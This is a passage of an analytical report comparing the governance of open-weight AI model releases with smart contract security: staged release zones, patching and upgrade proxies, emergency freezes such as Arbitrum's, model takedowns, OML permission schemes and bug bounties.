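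Thinking Machines wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, rather than move through the stages to full release on a fixed schedule. It says that a model held back today may become safe to release once defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which also proposes a tiered approach, objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that the conditions for it are safe.

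Thinking Machines did not take Inkling through the whole sequence. Outside testers had early access, but the weights and the hosted fine-tuning service were both available at launch on 15 July, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. The company held back only the smaller version, Inkling-Small, for further testing. It argues that Inkling posed little marginal risk, so the real test of its plan will be a model closer to the frontier.

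### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues, whose framework Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, sort models into three zones before release.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even for versions that other people have modified | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take protective measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by offering hosted access while evaluating whether to publish |
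| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a limit in a field such as hacking or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from yellow to green without changing, if defenders became better prepared. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

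They also say that if a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only measures outside the model remain. For example, hosting sites can restrict downloads, and defenders can share warnings and strengthen their own systems.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Many of the controls that make a yellow model tolerable depend on the developer running it, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that those controls become obsolete once the weights are published. Two weeks in the yellow zone don't make a model green unless something changes in that time, such as the model itself, the defences around it or the evidence about its risks. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but doesn't say which zone it was in or what finding justified publishing the weights. Z.AI helped write the framework and was well placed to provide these details.

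### No cap on published weights

Raiden's cap would have worked even against a flaw that nobody had imagined, and it would have kept working after launch. Limits on a hosted model can work similarly. The operator can admit only a thousand people, restrict how much each of them uses the model, and stop if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, there is no limit on the number of copies or on what people do with them.

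Lists of approved users also work less well for weights than for contracts. The network enforces a contract's list on every deposit, but a list of approved downloaders fails as soon as one of them shares the file. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

Hardware slows the spread of the largest models. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. But people can rent more powerful computers, and Solaiman and colleagues note that small models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer. Z.AI's licence also requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.AI security review before selling access to the model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That may restrain some large hosting services, but it doesn't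 stop criminals from using private copies.

The closest equivalent of a deposit cap is to publish a less capable model, as OpenAI did with the small versions of GPT-2, or a model without its sensitive modules. This limits what each copy can do, but much less precisely than a 250 WETH cap limits how much can be stolen, because other people can train the model further.

Earlier stages are still valuable, perhaps more so than for contracts. A contract team with a cap can keep learning after launch while its losses stay small. A model's developer has to learn as much as possible before publishing the weights, because anything it learns later comes too late to affect that decision. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those discoveries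 would have been useful whether or not Anthropic later released the model more widely.

### Does competition leave enough time?

A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the delay stops protecting anyone once a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. The time available for waiting seems to be shrinking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Thinking Machines also gives a safety reason for moving quickly, which is that defenders who spend too long studying one model may learn lessons that no longer apply to the next.

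This is a serious objection to long delays, but it does not show that two weeks was long enough for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's closest open-weight rival, Kimi K3, matched it on a general intelligence index but scored only 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against GLM-5.3's 54.4. The delay still had a purpose, because no open-weight competitor had yet matched GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity, the field that had prompted it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

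Z.AI said it would finish its security assessments before publishing the model, but it gave an approximate release date on the day it announced the model. A date helps customers plan, but it also pressures the developer to publish on time, even if the tests reveal a problem that calls for another month.

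## Can released weights be patched like an upgradeable contract?

A developer may discover a serious flaw in a model after releasing its weights. Smart contract teams that anticipate flaws often put their code behind an upgrade proxy, which lets them install a fix without any action from users. Model developers can also publish a corrected version, but getting it to people who already have the old one is much harder.

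### How an upgrade proxy works

A proxy relies on an Ethereum instruction called delegatecall, which lets one contract run another contract's code on the first contract's stored data. Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues describe the basic design in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*. Users send calls to the proxy, which holds the data and the address of a second contract, the logic contract. The proxy runs the logic contract's code and returns the result. The stored address points to the current version of the code.

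Suppose Alice has 10 tokens, and the first version of the code contains bZx's mistake, which let people create new tokens by sending their existing ones to themselves.

1. Alice calls the proxy's address to send 4 tokens to Bob. The proxy looks up the pointer, finds version 1 and runs its transfer function. The proxy's records now show 6 tokens for Alice. Version 1's own records stay empty.
2. The developers learn of the mistake and publish version 2 at a new address. Nothing changes for Alice yet.
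3. The holder of the admin key changes the pointer from version 1's address to version 2's.
4. Alice sends 2 tokens to herself, using the same address as before. Version 2 finds her 6 tokens in the proxy's records and leaves her with 6. Version 1 would have left her with 8.

Version 1 is still on the blockchain and anyone can call it directly, but doing so does not affect the balances in the proxy.

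The new code has to interpret the old data correctly, which is hard because contracts store data in numbered slots without labels. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how an upgrade to an investment contract called EFVault failed. The first version used one slot for the maximum deposit, a very large number. The second version used the same slot for a figure it needed to value deposits, but nobody replaced the old number. The contract then calculated profits that were far too high, and EFVault lost about $5.1 million.

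The main designs differ in where they put the upgrade function. In a transparent proxy, it is in the proxy, which handles the admin's calls and forwards everyone else's to the logic contract. Separating calls this way prevents mix-ups when the two contracts have functions with the same short identifier. In the Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard (UUPS), the upgrade function is part of the replaceable code. This makes the proxy simpler, but if the developers install a version without a working upgrade function, they can never upgrade the contract again. In a beacon design, many proxies look up the current version in one shared place, so a single change updates them all.

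### The record of upgrades

Wang and colleagues searched Ethereum and BSC, a similar network, and found 830,387 upgradeable contracts. Only about 10 percent of them had ever changed their code. In an older dataset, 92 percent of 1,660 proxies had never been upgraded. Most owners have therefore never used their power to upgrade, but it can still be useful in an emergency.

The researchers also collected 37 security incidents that involved upgrades or the machinery for making them.

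| What went wrong | Incidents | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone installed malicious code | 14 | Radiant, about $58 million |
| The new code had a flaw | 12 | SafeMoon, about $8 million |
| Old and new parts did not fit together | 7 | Aave, about $110 million frozen |
| Developers set the contract up incorrectly | 4 | Parity, about $155 million locked permanently |

A SafeMoon upgrade added a function for creating tokens that only approved accounts should have been able to use. A misplaced exclamation mark reversed the rule, so everyone except the approved accounts could use it.

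Wang and colleagues put the total losses at more than $400 million. That seems to include the money at Aave, which was inaccessible for a week but not lost. Without it, the listed losses come to roughly $350 million. The total also leaves out the thefts that upgrades prevented, so it can't be used to judge whether upgrades do more harm than good. Aztec Labs, for example, was able to fix a critical flaw reported in 2023.

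### A power to repair is a power to steal

Whoever holds the admin key can use an upgrade to steal the balances, which is why some developers reject upgrades altogether. In most of the 14 malicious upgrades, the attacker had stolen a key. At Wilder World, control of one governing contract was enough to install malicious code in eight others. Owners can also steal the money themselves, as Wang and colleagues believe happened at Meerkat Finance, which lost about $32 million.

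Teams can reduce this danger with a multisig, which requires several signatures, so one stolen key is not enough. Radiant used a multisig, but the attackers compromised several keys at once. A multisig also fails if the signers misunderstand what they are approving, as happened at Bybit.

Another limit is a delay like the one Marx allows. The team gives the admin power to a second contract, called a timelock, which announces each upgrade and carries it out only after a set time. The delay lets users withdraw first, and may give a team whose key has been stolen time to respond. But it is only useful if somebody is watching, and Wang and colleagues found that the usual websites for inspecting contracts failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 contracts that had changed their code. A delay also slows honest repairs, and an attacker may work out the flaw from the announced fix before it takes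 effect.

### Is there a pointer to move?

Alice's upgrade worked because everyone used one address, someone could change the pointer, and the old code could no longer reach the balances. A hosted model meets all three conditions, but released weights do not.

| | Contract behind a proxy | Hosted model | Download page | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everyone use one address? | Yes | Yes | Only to download | No |
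| Who can change the version? | Holder of the admin key | Operator | Developer, for later downloads | Holder of the copy |
| Does the old version stop working for users? | Yes | Yes, if the operator withdraws it | No | Only if the holder replaces it |

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it did something much like moving a pointer. Operators also offer business customers dated model versions that stay unchanged until a retirement date, after which requests to them fail.

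A developer can partly patch a released model by replacing the files on its Hugging Face page. Some programs that load the model from there will detect the change and download the new files, unless the user has requested a particular version or is working offline. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that developers often change files there without giving the new version its own label, so two people who think they have the same model may have different weights.

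Replacing the files also doesn't change the versions other people have made. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, the site had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Qwen's own team had published only 54 of these. If the team found a flaw in an original model, other people would have to update nearly all the conversions, because there is no beacon through which one update could reach every derived model. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one popular model can cause related failures in many applications.

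### How quickly do people change models?

People are slow to replace hosted models even when a shutdown forces them to, and nobody with a private copy faces such a deadline. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to code on GitHub that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82 percent of the replacements came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days, though some of the applications were probably not in active use. Longer notice seemed to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning about one of its programming interfaces, only 13 percent of the replacements were late.

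Developers who build open models into their software rarely replace them. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) compared successive releases of 310 software projects. From one release to the next, projects changed which models they used 14.4 percent of the time and which ordinary software libraries they used 38.1 percent of the time. Of the individual changes to models, 89 percent were additions and only 3 percent were replacements. These projects tend to add models as they grow and keep the old ones in the code.

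Companies that serve open models keep old versions available too. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests that passed through their company's routing service in late 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received more requests than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, and people were still using Qwen2.5-72B after the release of Qwen3. This is a snapshot of one service's customers, so it shows that old versions stay in use but not how fast people leave them.

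People also keep downloading older models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 were downloaded more than 500 million times in 2025, although both came out in 2024. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models in the first months of 2026 was published that year, and 13 dated from 2022. These figures provide little evidence about chatbots, because small models for tasks such as searching text dominate the downloads, and automated systems may download the same file many times.

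The most detailed evidence is about the software that runs models, not the weights. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of internet scans for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using open models on one's own computer. For each of the five security fixes it examined, at most 2.9 percent of the machines that had lacked the fix had installed it at the same internet address by the end of the year. Between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared, and some of their owners may have upgraded at a new address. The most common version over the whole year, 0.1.33, came one release before the fix for a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on the machine. The share of machines without that fix rose from 7.9 to 9.3 percent.

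For some of the other fixes, the share of outdated machines fell a good deal. Xu and colleagues found that this was mainly because new machines arrived with newer software and old ones disappeared, rather than because owners patched existing machines. A corrected model might spread the same way, reaching new users first and existing users hardly at all. The comparison isn't exact, because people who leave such a machine open to the internet are probably more careless than average, and installing a new version of a program is usually easier than testing a new model.

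There is some evidence that people are moving to newer models faster. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counts how many scientific papers adopt each model each year, and estimates lifespans from 57 models whose use rose and then fell. But researchers who switch to newer models don't necessarily delete the old ones, and those who want to repeat an experiment have good reason to keep them, because a hosted model can change between runs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which two hosted OpenAI models' results changed by up to 60 percent between March and June 2023.

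None of these studies measured how many people adopt a version released to fix a safety problem. Careful users might install one quickly if it worked as well as the original. But if uptake were slow or incomplete, anyone who wanted the dangerous version could still find the old files in many places.

### Keeping part of the model back

Some researchers would rather publish most of a model and keep control of an essential part, for example by running some of its layers on a server. Users would have to contact the server for every answer, so the model's owner could cut someone off or replace those layers with corrected ones. Withholding a model's sensitive modules is a milder version of this idea, which researchers have tested only at small scale.

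A determined customer might reconstruct the missing part from the answers. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, prove a general result about this for any model that people can use only with permission. An attacker can probably train a close copy after collecting N authorised answers, where

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance of failure, and C is a constant. Halving that error takes four times as many answers. For a large model the number of answers could be enormous, and the result doesn't account for the cost of the training. Still, it means an owner has to limit how many answers each customer gets, which is awkward for a business that sells answers. Customers might also pool their answers.

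A hardware lock keeps the whole model on the user's machine in encrypted form. A protected area of the processor obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model, without letting even the machine's owner look inside. According to Cheng's slides on *OML*, from a 2025 talk, the drawbacks are that users need suitable chips and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Tse and colleagues call hardware and encryption methods promising but say nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

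The user's machine can also calculate with encrypted weights without decrypting them, a technique called fully homomorphic encryption. The result is encrypted too, and only the owner has the key to read it. The mathematics is sound, but Cheng estimates that the technique takes about 1,000 times as much computation, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. It also works only with whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights, which may make the model worse. Cheng concludes that the drawbacks of these approaches are too great for most model makers to accept.

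### The OML proposal

Cheng and colleagues propose OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), which would let people run a model on their own computers, but only with the owner's permission for each use. The proposal began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial purpose as well as a safety one.

Suppose a clinic has a question for such a model. Its computer turns the question into a short code and sends the code to the model's owner. If the owner approves, it sends back a token that works only for that question. The clinic itself then runs the model, which answers normally with the token and poorly without it.

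The token check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. If it were a separate step before the model runs, anyone with the file could find it and delete it. Cheng and colleagues prove that building in the check this way is possible if a very strong method of scrambling programs exists for the models in question. They also prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers.

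Cheng suggests a smart contract could hold the controlling part, if that part is small enough. Users could then read the rules for granting permission, and the owner could not quietly change them unless the contract was upgradeable. Everyone would call the same address, as with a proxy. If the contract stopped issuing tokens for an old version, users would have to move to the new one.

This approach has two problems. First, an ordinary Ethereum contract can't keep data secret, because every node stores its data and repeats its calculations. The contract could record who has permission, but something else would have to hold the key that produces the tokens. Second, if the short code hides the clinic's question, as it should to protect patients, neither the owner nor the contract can tell a harmless question from a harmful one. They could refuse a customer or limit how much that customer uses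 the model, but they couldn't screen questions for harmful content as a hosted service's filters do.

The version that exists, OML 1.0, is much more modest. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to thousands of secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that host the model sign a licence promising to report and pay for its use. Inspectors ask public services the secret questions to catch any that give the unusual answers but haven't reported using the model. The researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-weight version of Llama with no measurable loss of quality, and most of the fingerprints survived further training.

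This may help an owner collect fees, but it does not block any answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the inspectors can't catch someone who uses the model privately, and that the owner can't take back access once a host has the model. OML 1.0 therefore lacks the "loyal" part of its name, the part that matters most for safety. Cheng and colleagues expect the full version to take years of research.

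Even a perfect version would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense, which is why Cheng's slides use the term "open-access". Researchers could not freely examine the protected parts, and a company would need permission that covered fine-tuning or merging if it wanted to do either. Every user would also depend on the owner, or whoever runs the permission system, to keep issuing tokens, so a clinic that chose a local model to avoid being cut off by a supplier could still be cut off.

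## Can anyone stop a contract or a model in an emergency?

Even a team with an upgrade proxy needs time to write and check a repair, and a thief can empty a contract in minutes. Many teams therefore keep a way to pause the contract while they repair it. If a team can't pause the contract, or the money has already left, only the people who run the underlying network can still help. Nobody can pause released weights, but most people rely on companies to host or run them, and those companies can refuse.

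### Pausing a contract

A contract with a pause function usually stores a value that is either "running" or "paused", which an admin key can switch. Each function that the team wants to be able to stop checks this value first and fails if the contract is paused. If WETH had such a switch, a pause would block a thief's withdrawal, but it would also block Alice's. Her balance would stay in the table until the team lifted the pause.

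A key that can only pause a contract doesn't let its holder take the money or change the code, so a team can save time by requiring fewer signatures for a pause than for an upgrade. The holder can still trap everyone's deposits, so some teams let the power expire. Balancer, an exchange on Ethereum, did this with its second version. In November 2025, thieves took about $128 million from that version, by early estimates. The team could pause the newer pools, but its power to pause many older ones had expired.

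A pause also has to come in time. The first Aztec Connect theft took a single transaction, so a pause would have helped only if someone had acted on the warning that came six minutes earlier.

Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens have a narrower switch that blocks only particular addresses. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, more than four times as much as the Bybit thieves took. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

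Thieves can also use emergency powers. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had a security council with administrative rights over its contracts. According to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith, the attackers posed as a trading company, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million to seem genuine. They then obtained approvals that the council had signed in advance. On 1 April 2026 they used the approvals to make a worthless token acceptable as collateral and remove the withdrawal limits, then took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

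### The DAO and Parity

The people who run Ethereum's nodes have overridden a contract because of a theft only once, in 2016. An attacker had taken about 3.6 million ether from a fund called the DAO, roughly a third of its holdings, but the fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Developers used that time to propose a change to Ethereum itself.

In an informal, non-binding vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87 percent of votes were for the change, but people voted with only around 5 percent of all ether. The decision lay with the people running nodes and the miners, who produced the blocks at the time, and most of them installed the new software. On 20 July the software moved the DAO's ether into a contract from which investors could claim refunds. This changed only the balances and left the record of the theft on the blockchain, although people often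 call it rewriting history.

Some objected that a network which reverses one contract's results can reverse any other's. They kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had the stolen coins there, but they were worth far less because most people had switched to the new version.

In November 2017 the network had another chance to intervene. Many wallets made by the company Parity relied on one shared contract for their code. Parity had left that contract without an owner, and a user claimed ownership and then destroyed it. About 514,000 ether has been stuck since. The following April a developer proposed restoring the missing code. In another informal vote, weighted by ether, about 55 percent was against and 39 percent in favour. Parity said it did not want to split the network, and nobody implemented the proposal.

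The Parity repair would have been technically easier than the DAO repair, since no thief had the money. Support was probably weaker because fewer people stood to gain. The DAO had held about 14 percent of all ether, while the Parity wallets held about half of one percent. By 2018 people had also seen the DAO repair split the network in two.

### How Arbitrum moved a thief's ether

Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and reports the results to Ethereum. It connects to Ethereum through upgradeable contracts, and any nine of the 12 members of its Security Council can sign an immediate change to them. The council can therefore intervene in a single transaction, whereas a similar intervention on Ethereum in 2016 took weeks of argument among its users.

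KelpDAO is a service whose token, rsETH, represents ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. On 18 April 2026 an attacker exploited the bridge that moved rsETH between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm each message, and that verifier accepted a false one. The attacker received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, that were not backed by any ether. According to Global Ledger, which traces cryptocurrency, the attacker borrowed about $236 million against these tokens and ended up with 75,700 ETH on Ethereum and 30,766 ETH on Arbitrum.

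Late on 20 April, New York time, the council took the part on Arbitrum, worth about $71 million. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the method:

1. The council upgraded the Inbox, the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a message in someone else's name.
2. It used this function to send a transfer in the attacker's name, which moved the ether to an address that only Arbitrum's governance could control.
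3. It restored the original Inbox.

All three steps happened in one transaction, so nobody else could use the new function in between. The council did not need the attacker's key, and no other account changed.

The council acted without asking the holders of Arbitrum's governance token, who vote on changes to the network. Travers Smith quotes a member who described "countless hours of debates", and law enforcement agencies advised on the attacker's identity. The freeze worked partly because the attacker had left the ether in place for two days. Nobody could freeze the ether that the attacker held on Ethereum, which was more than twice as much. By the next morning, the attacker was converting some of the rest into bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

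### Was the freeze right?

Supporters argued that people who can return stolen money should do so. The council had acted on one account and could not spend the money without another vote. Opponents replied that a council able to freeze a thief's money could later be compelled to freeze anyone's, as The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* explains.

Several people who approved of the freeze still worried about the power behind it. In replies to the council's announcement, one noted that the council had published no criteria for acting. Another, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the ability to impersonate any address could be used for more than recovering stolen funds, and asked what would have to happen before Arbitrum gave it up. Travers Smith raises the possibility that a council could make a tracing error and take money from an innocent person, who would then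 have a claim against it.

The council already had this power before the freeze because it could upgrade Arbitrum's contracts, but many users may not have known. Removing the power would have a drawback too, since the council also uses its emergency authority to make repairs. In May it fixed a flaw in Arbitrum's governance contracts, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) of 24 May. Published criteria for using the power seem better than abolishing the council or trusting its judgement, though nine members could still choose to ignore them.

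The worry about compulsion was reasonable. On 1 May, 11 days after the freeze, lawyers for clients with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's token holders. The lawyers argued that the ether was North Korean property because investigators had blamed North Korean hackers for the theft.

### What became of the money

The token holders had meanwhile been voting on whether to give the ether to a fund for the theft's victims. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that about 91 percent of the votes were in favour and nearly all the rest were abstentions. This preliminary vote could not transfer the ether, and the notice was now an obstacle to any transfer.

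Aave, the lending service that had accepted much of the worthless collateral, asked a federal court in Manhattan to lift the notice. On 8 May the judge allowed the token holders to transfer the ether to Aave LLC, but the restriction would still apply after the transfer. yyctrader notes in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the order did not settle whether the creditors could claim the money.

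Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) therefore put a revised plan to a binding vote. Aave LLC would receive the ether but could not spend, lend or distribute it without the court's permission. In the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion, the governance team of L2BEAT, which studies layer-2 networks, said it had voted in favour, partly because the plan would end the token holders' direct involvement. Another delegate wanted a standing policy for money that the council freezes.

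The council used its method again on 30 October, against the Binance thieves. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that nine of the 12 members approved. They moved 8,425 ETH and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), which is written by AI from published sources. Together they were worth about $30 million, less than half of one percent of what the thieves took. As before, token holders were to vote on where the money should go, but a court became involved. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that an Abu Dhabi judge approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen funds to hand them over, and lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

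| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity, 2017 | Arbitrum, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Theft of 3.6 million ETH | 514,000 ETH stuck | Theft, with 30,766 ETH on Arbitrum |
| Who could act | Ethereum's nodes and miners | Ethereum's nodes and miners | Nine of 12 council members |
| Vote before acting | 87 percent for, not binding | 55 percent against, not binding | None by token holders |
| Result | Refunds, and a split network | No rescue | Ether frozen, ownership left to a court |

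### Who could stop a model?

No network has to approve each use of an open-weight model, but three kinds of organisation have some power to stop its use: platforms that offer the files for download, companies that run open models for paying customers, and owners of the large computing clusters that the biggest models need. Tse and colleagues describe download platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after release, because these organisations can check who their users are and watch for misuse.

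These organisations differ from Ethereum's nodes because a single one that refuses to cooperate can keep a fully working model available. The people who rejected the DAO rescue ended up with a less valuable coin, because money is worth little if most others won't accept it. A model's usefulness doesn't depend on others accepting it, so if 99 platforms delete a model and one keeps it, the remaining copy works as well as before.

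### What happened when developers withdrew models

After the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted them or helped people download them, but the files were already spreading through a file-sharing system with no central server. Within days of the leak, hobbyists had written software to run the model on laptops. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

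In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it and put copies back on Hugging Face, and companies that run open models kept offering it. Microsoft had little basis for objecting because WizardLM-2 came with Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone copy and share the work, whereas LLaMA's licence had restricted who could use it.

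In August 2024, Runway deleted the Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. Runway gave no public reason. Stanford researchers had reported in December 2023 that the training data for such models included images of child sexual abuse, and had recommended that sites stop distributing versions of 1.5 without safeguards. The deletion did not affect anyone who had saved the file, but programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them to a copy, which users soon provided on the same site.

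In the last two cases the developer removed its own page, but Hugging Face let other people's copies stay. A stricter platform could have removed the copies too, though its users may go elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

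A company can also stop running a model without withdrawing the weights. In November 2025 Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. A US senator had complained that Gemma invented a criminal accusation against her. Developers could still download Gemma or use it through Google's programming interface. Removing it from the website was a reasonable response to that harm, which came from people treating a developers' tool as a source of facts, but it would not have stopped deliberate misuse.

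### Do use restrictions survive modification?

To enforce a developer's rules, a platform has to know which rules apply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the licences of 500 leading open-weight models. About 61 percent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which do not allow developers to ban particular uses. Another 18 percent had custom licences with use restrictions, and 3 percent were Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

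Use restrictions can disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the result. Tse and colleagues cite *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and others, May 2026) for the finding that modified versions do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes one way this happens. The original has a responsible-AI licence, which allows modification but forbids certain harmful uses, and the person who uploads the new version gives it a licence without those prohibitions.

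Criminals would ignore the terms anyway, so the loss matters more for companies that try to comply, because they may believe they have permission for a use the original developer prohibited. The loss also makes a takedown harder, since a platform that searches for a model by its licence or name will miss relabelled versions. Searching for identical files will miss modified versions too, because changing a single weight completely changes a file's cryptographic fingerprint. Researchers have methods for inferring which original a modified model came from, but Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these methods with some effort.

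### Why removal can still matter

Most people who try a model have no special reason to want that particular model. They search a familiar site, then click a button or let a program download the files. If the model is gone, many will choose another, and a newcomer looking for a harmful version may give up or download something less capable. Removal deters these people by making the model less convenient to get, but it doesn't stop anyone who already has a private copy.

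Removal can have a larger effect on a very large model, because fewer people can run it themselves. A rough minimum for the memory it needs is:

memory ≥ number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often compress weights to half a byte each. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A model with 1 trillion weights, as some Chinese open models have, takes up 500 gigabytes. Running it requires at least seven specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus space for users' conversations. Most people would instead pay a company to run such a model, and the company would have the same control over them as the operator of any hosted model. If every major company dropped the model, most of its users would lose access even though the weights were still public.

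But a customer refused by one company can go to another, perhaps in a different country, so the protection is only as strong as the least careful host. A capable attacker can also rent a server with eight such chips and run the model there. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Removing a model from the usual services hinders these groups least.

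A cloud company could still cut off a customer who misuses an open-weight model on a rented server. Cloud companies know who pays them and how much computing each customer uses, but they don't normally inspect what customers run, and many customers choose them for that privacy. A long fine-tuning run on hundreds of chips might attract attention, but a single server running a model for a criminal looks much like one running a model for a hospital.

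## What do bug bounties achieve when the fix cannot reach every copy?

A bug bounty pays people to look for flaws before anyone has noticed trouble, whereas pauses and takedowns help only afterward. It works best when the recipient of a report can repair the flaw before anyone else learns of it. Nobody can repair an immutable contract, and a model's developer cannot repair the copies people already have.

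### From private report to payment

Many contract teams run their bounties through the platform Immunefi. Someone who finds a flaw tests it on a private copy of the blockchain, where no real money can move, and sends the team a report with a working demonstration. The team grades the flaw mainly by the damage it could do.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical | Someone could steal deposits or freeze them permanently |
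| High | Someone could freeze deposits for a time |
| Medium | Someone could harm users without profiting from it |
| Low | The contract fails to pay promised returns but loses no value |

The team repairs the contract or moves the money somewhere safe, pays the finder, and often publishes a description of the flaw. Finders who publish the flaw before the repair can break the platform's rules and lose their reward.

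In February 2022, a researcher who uses the name satya0x reported a flaw in Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. An earlier repair had left part of Wormhole's upgradeable contract without a proper owner, much as Parity had done in 2017, and an attacker could have locked up users' money permanently. Wormhole fixed the flaw the same day and paid a record $10 million bounty, according to Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review*.

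### Ten percent of the money at risk

Immunefi's *A DeFi Security Standard* proposed that the reward for a critical flaw should be up to 10 percent of the money it endangers. If a flaw could empty a contract holding $50 million, the finder could earn up to $5 million:

10% × $50 million = $5 million

The proposal compares this to marine salvage, in which someone who saves a ship earns a share of its value. The reward is also meant to tempt thieves, who have to pay to launder stolen money and risk having it frozen or going to prison. A thief who expects to end up with less than a tenth of the $50 million would do better to report the flaw. Some thieves surely expect to keep more, so the reward won't persuade all of them. Honest finders need less persuading, but they still need to earn a living.

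In practice, teams often cap bounties at a much lower amount. One programme on Immunefi pays 10 percent of the funds affected, with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $50,000.

| Funds affected | 10 percent | Reward under that programme |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $50 million | $5 million | $50,000 |

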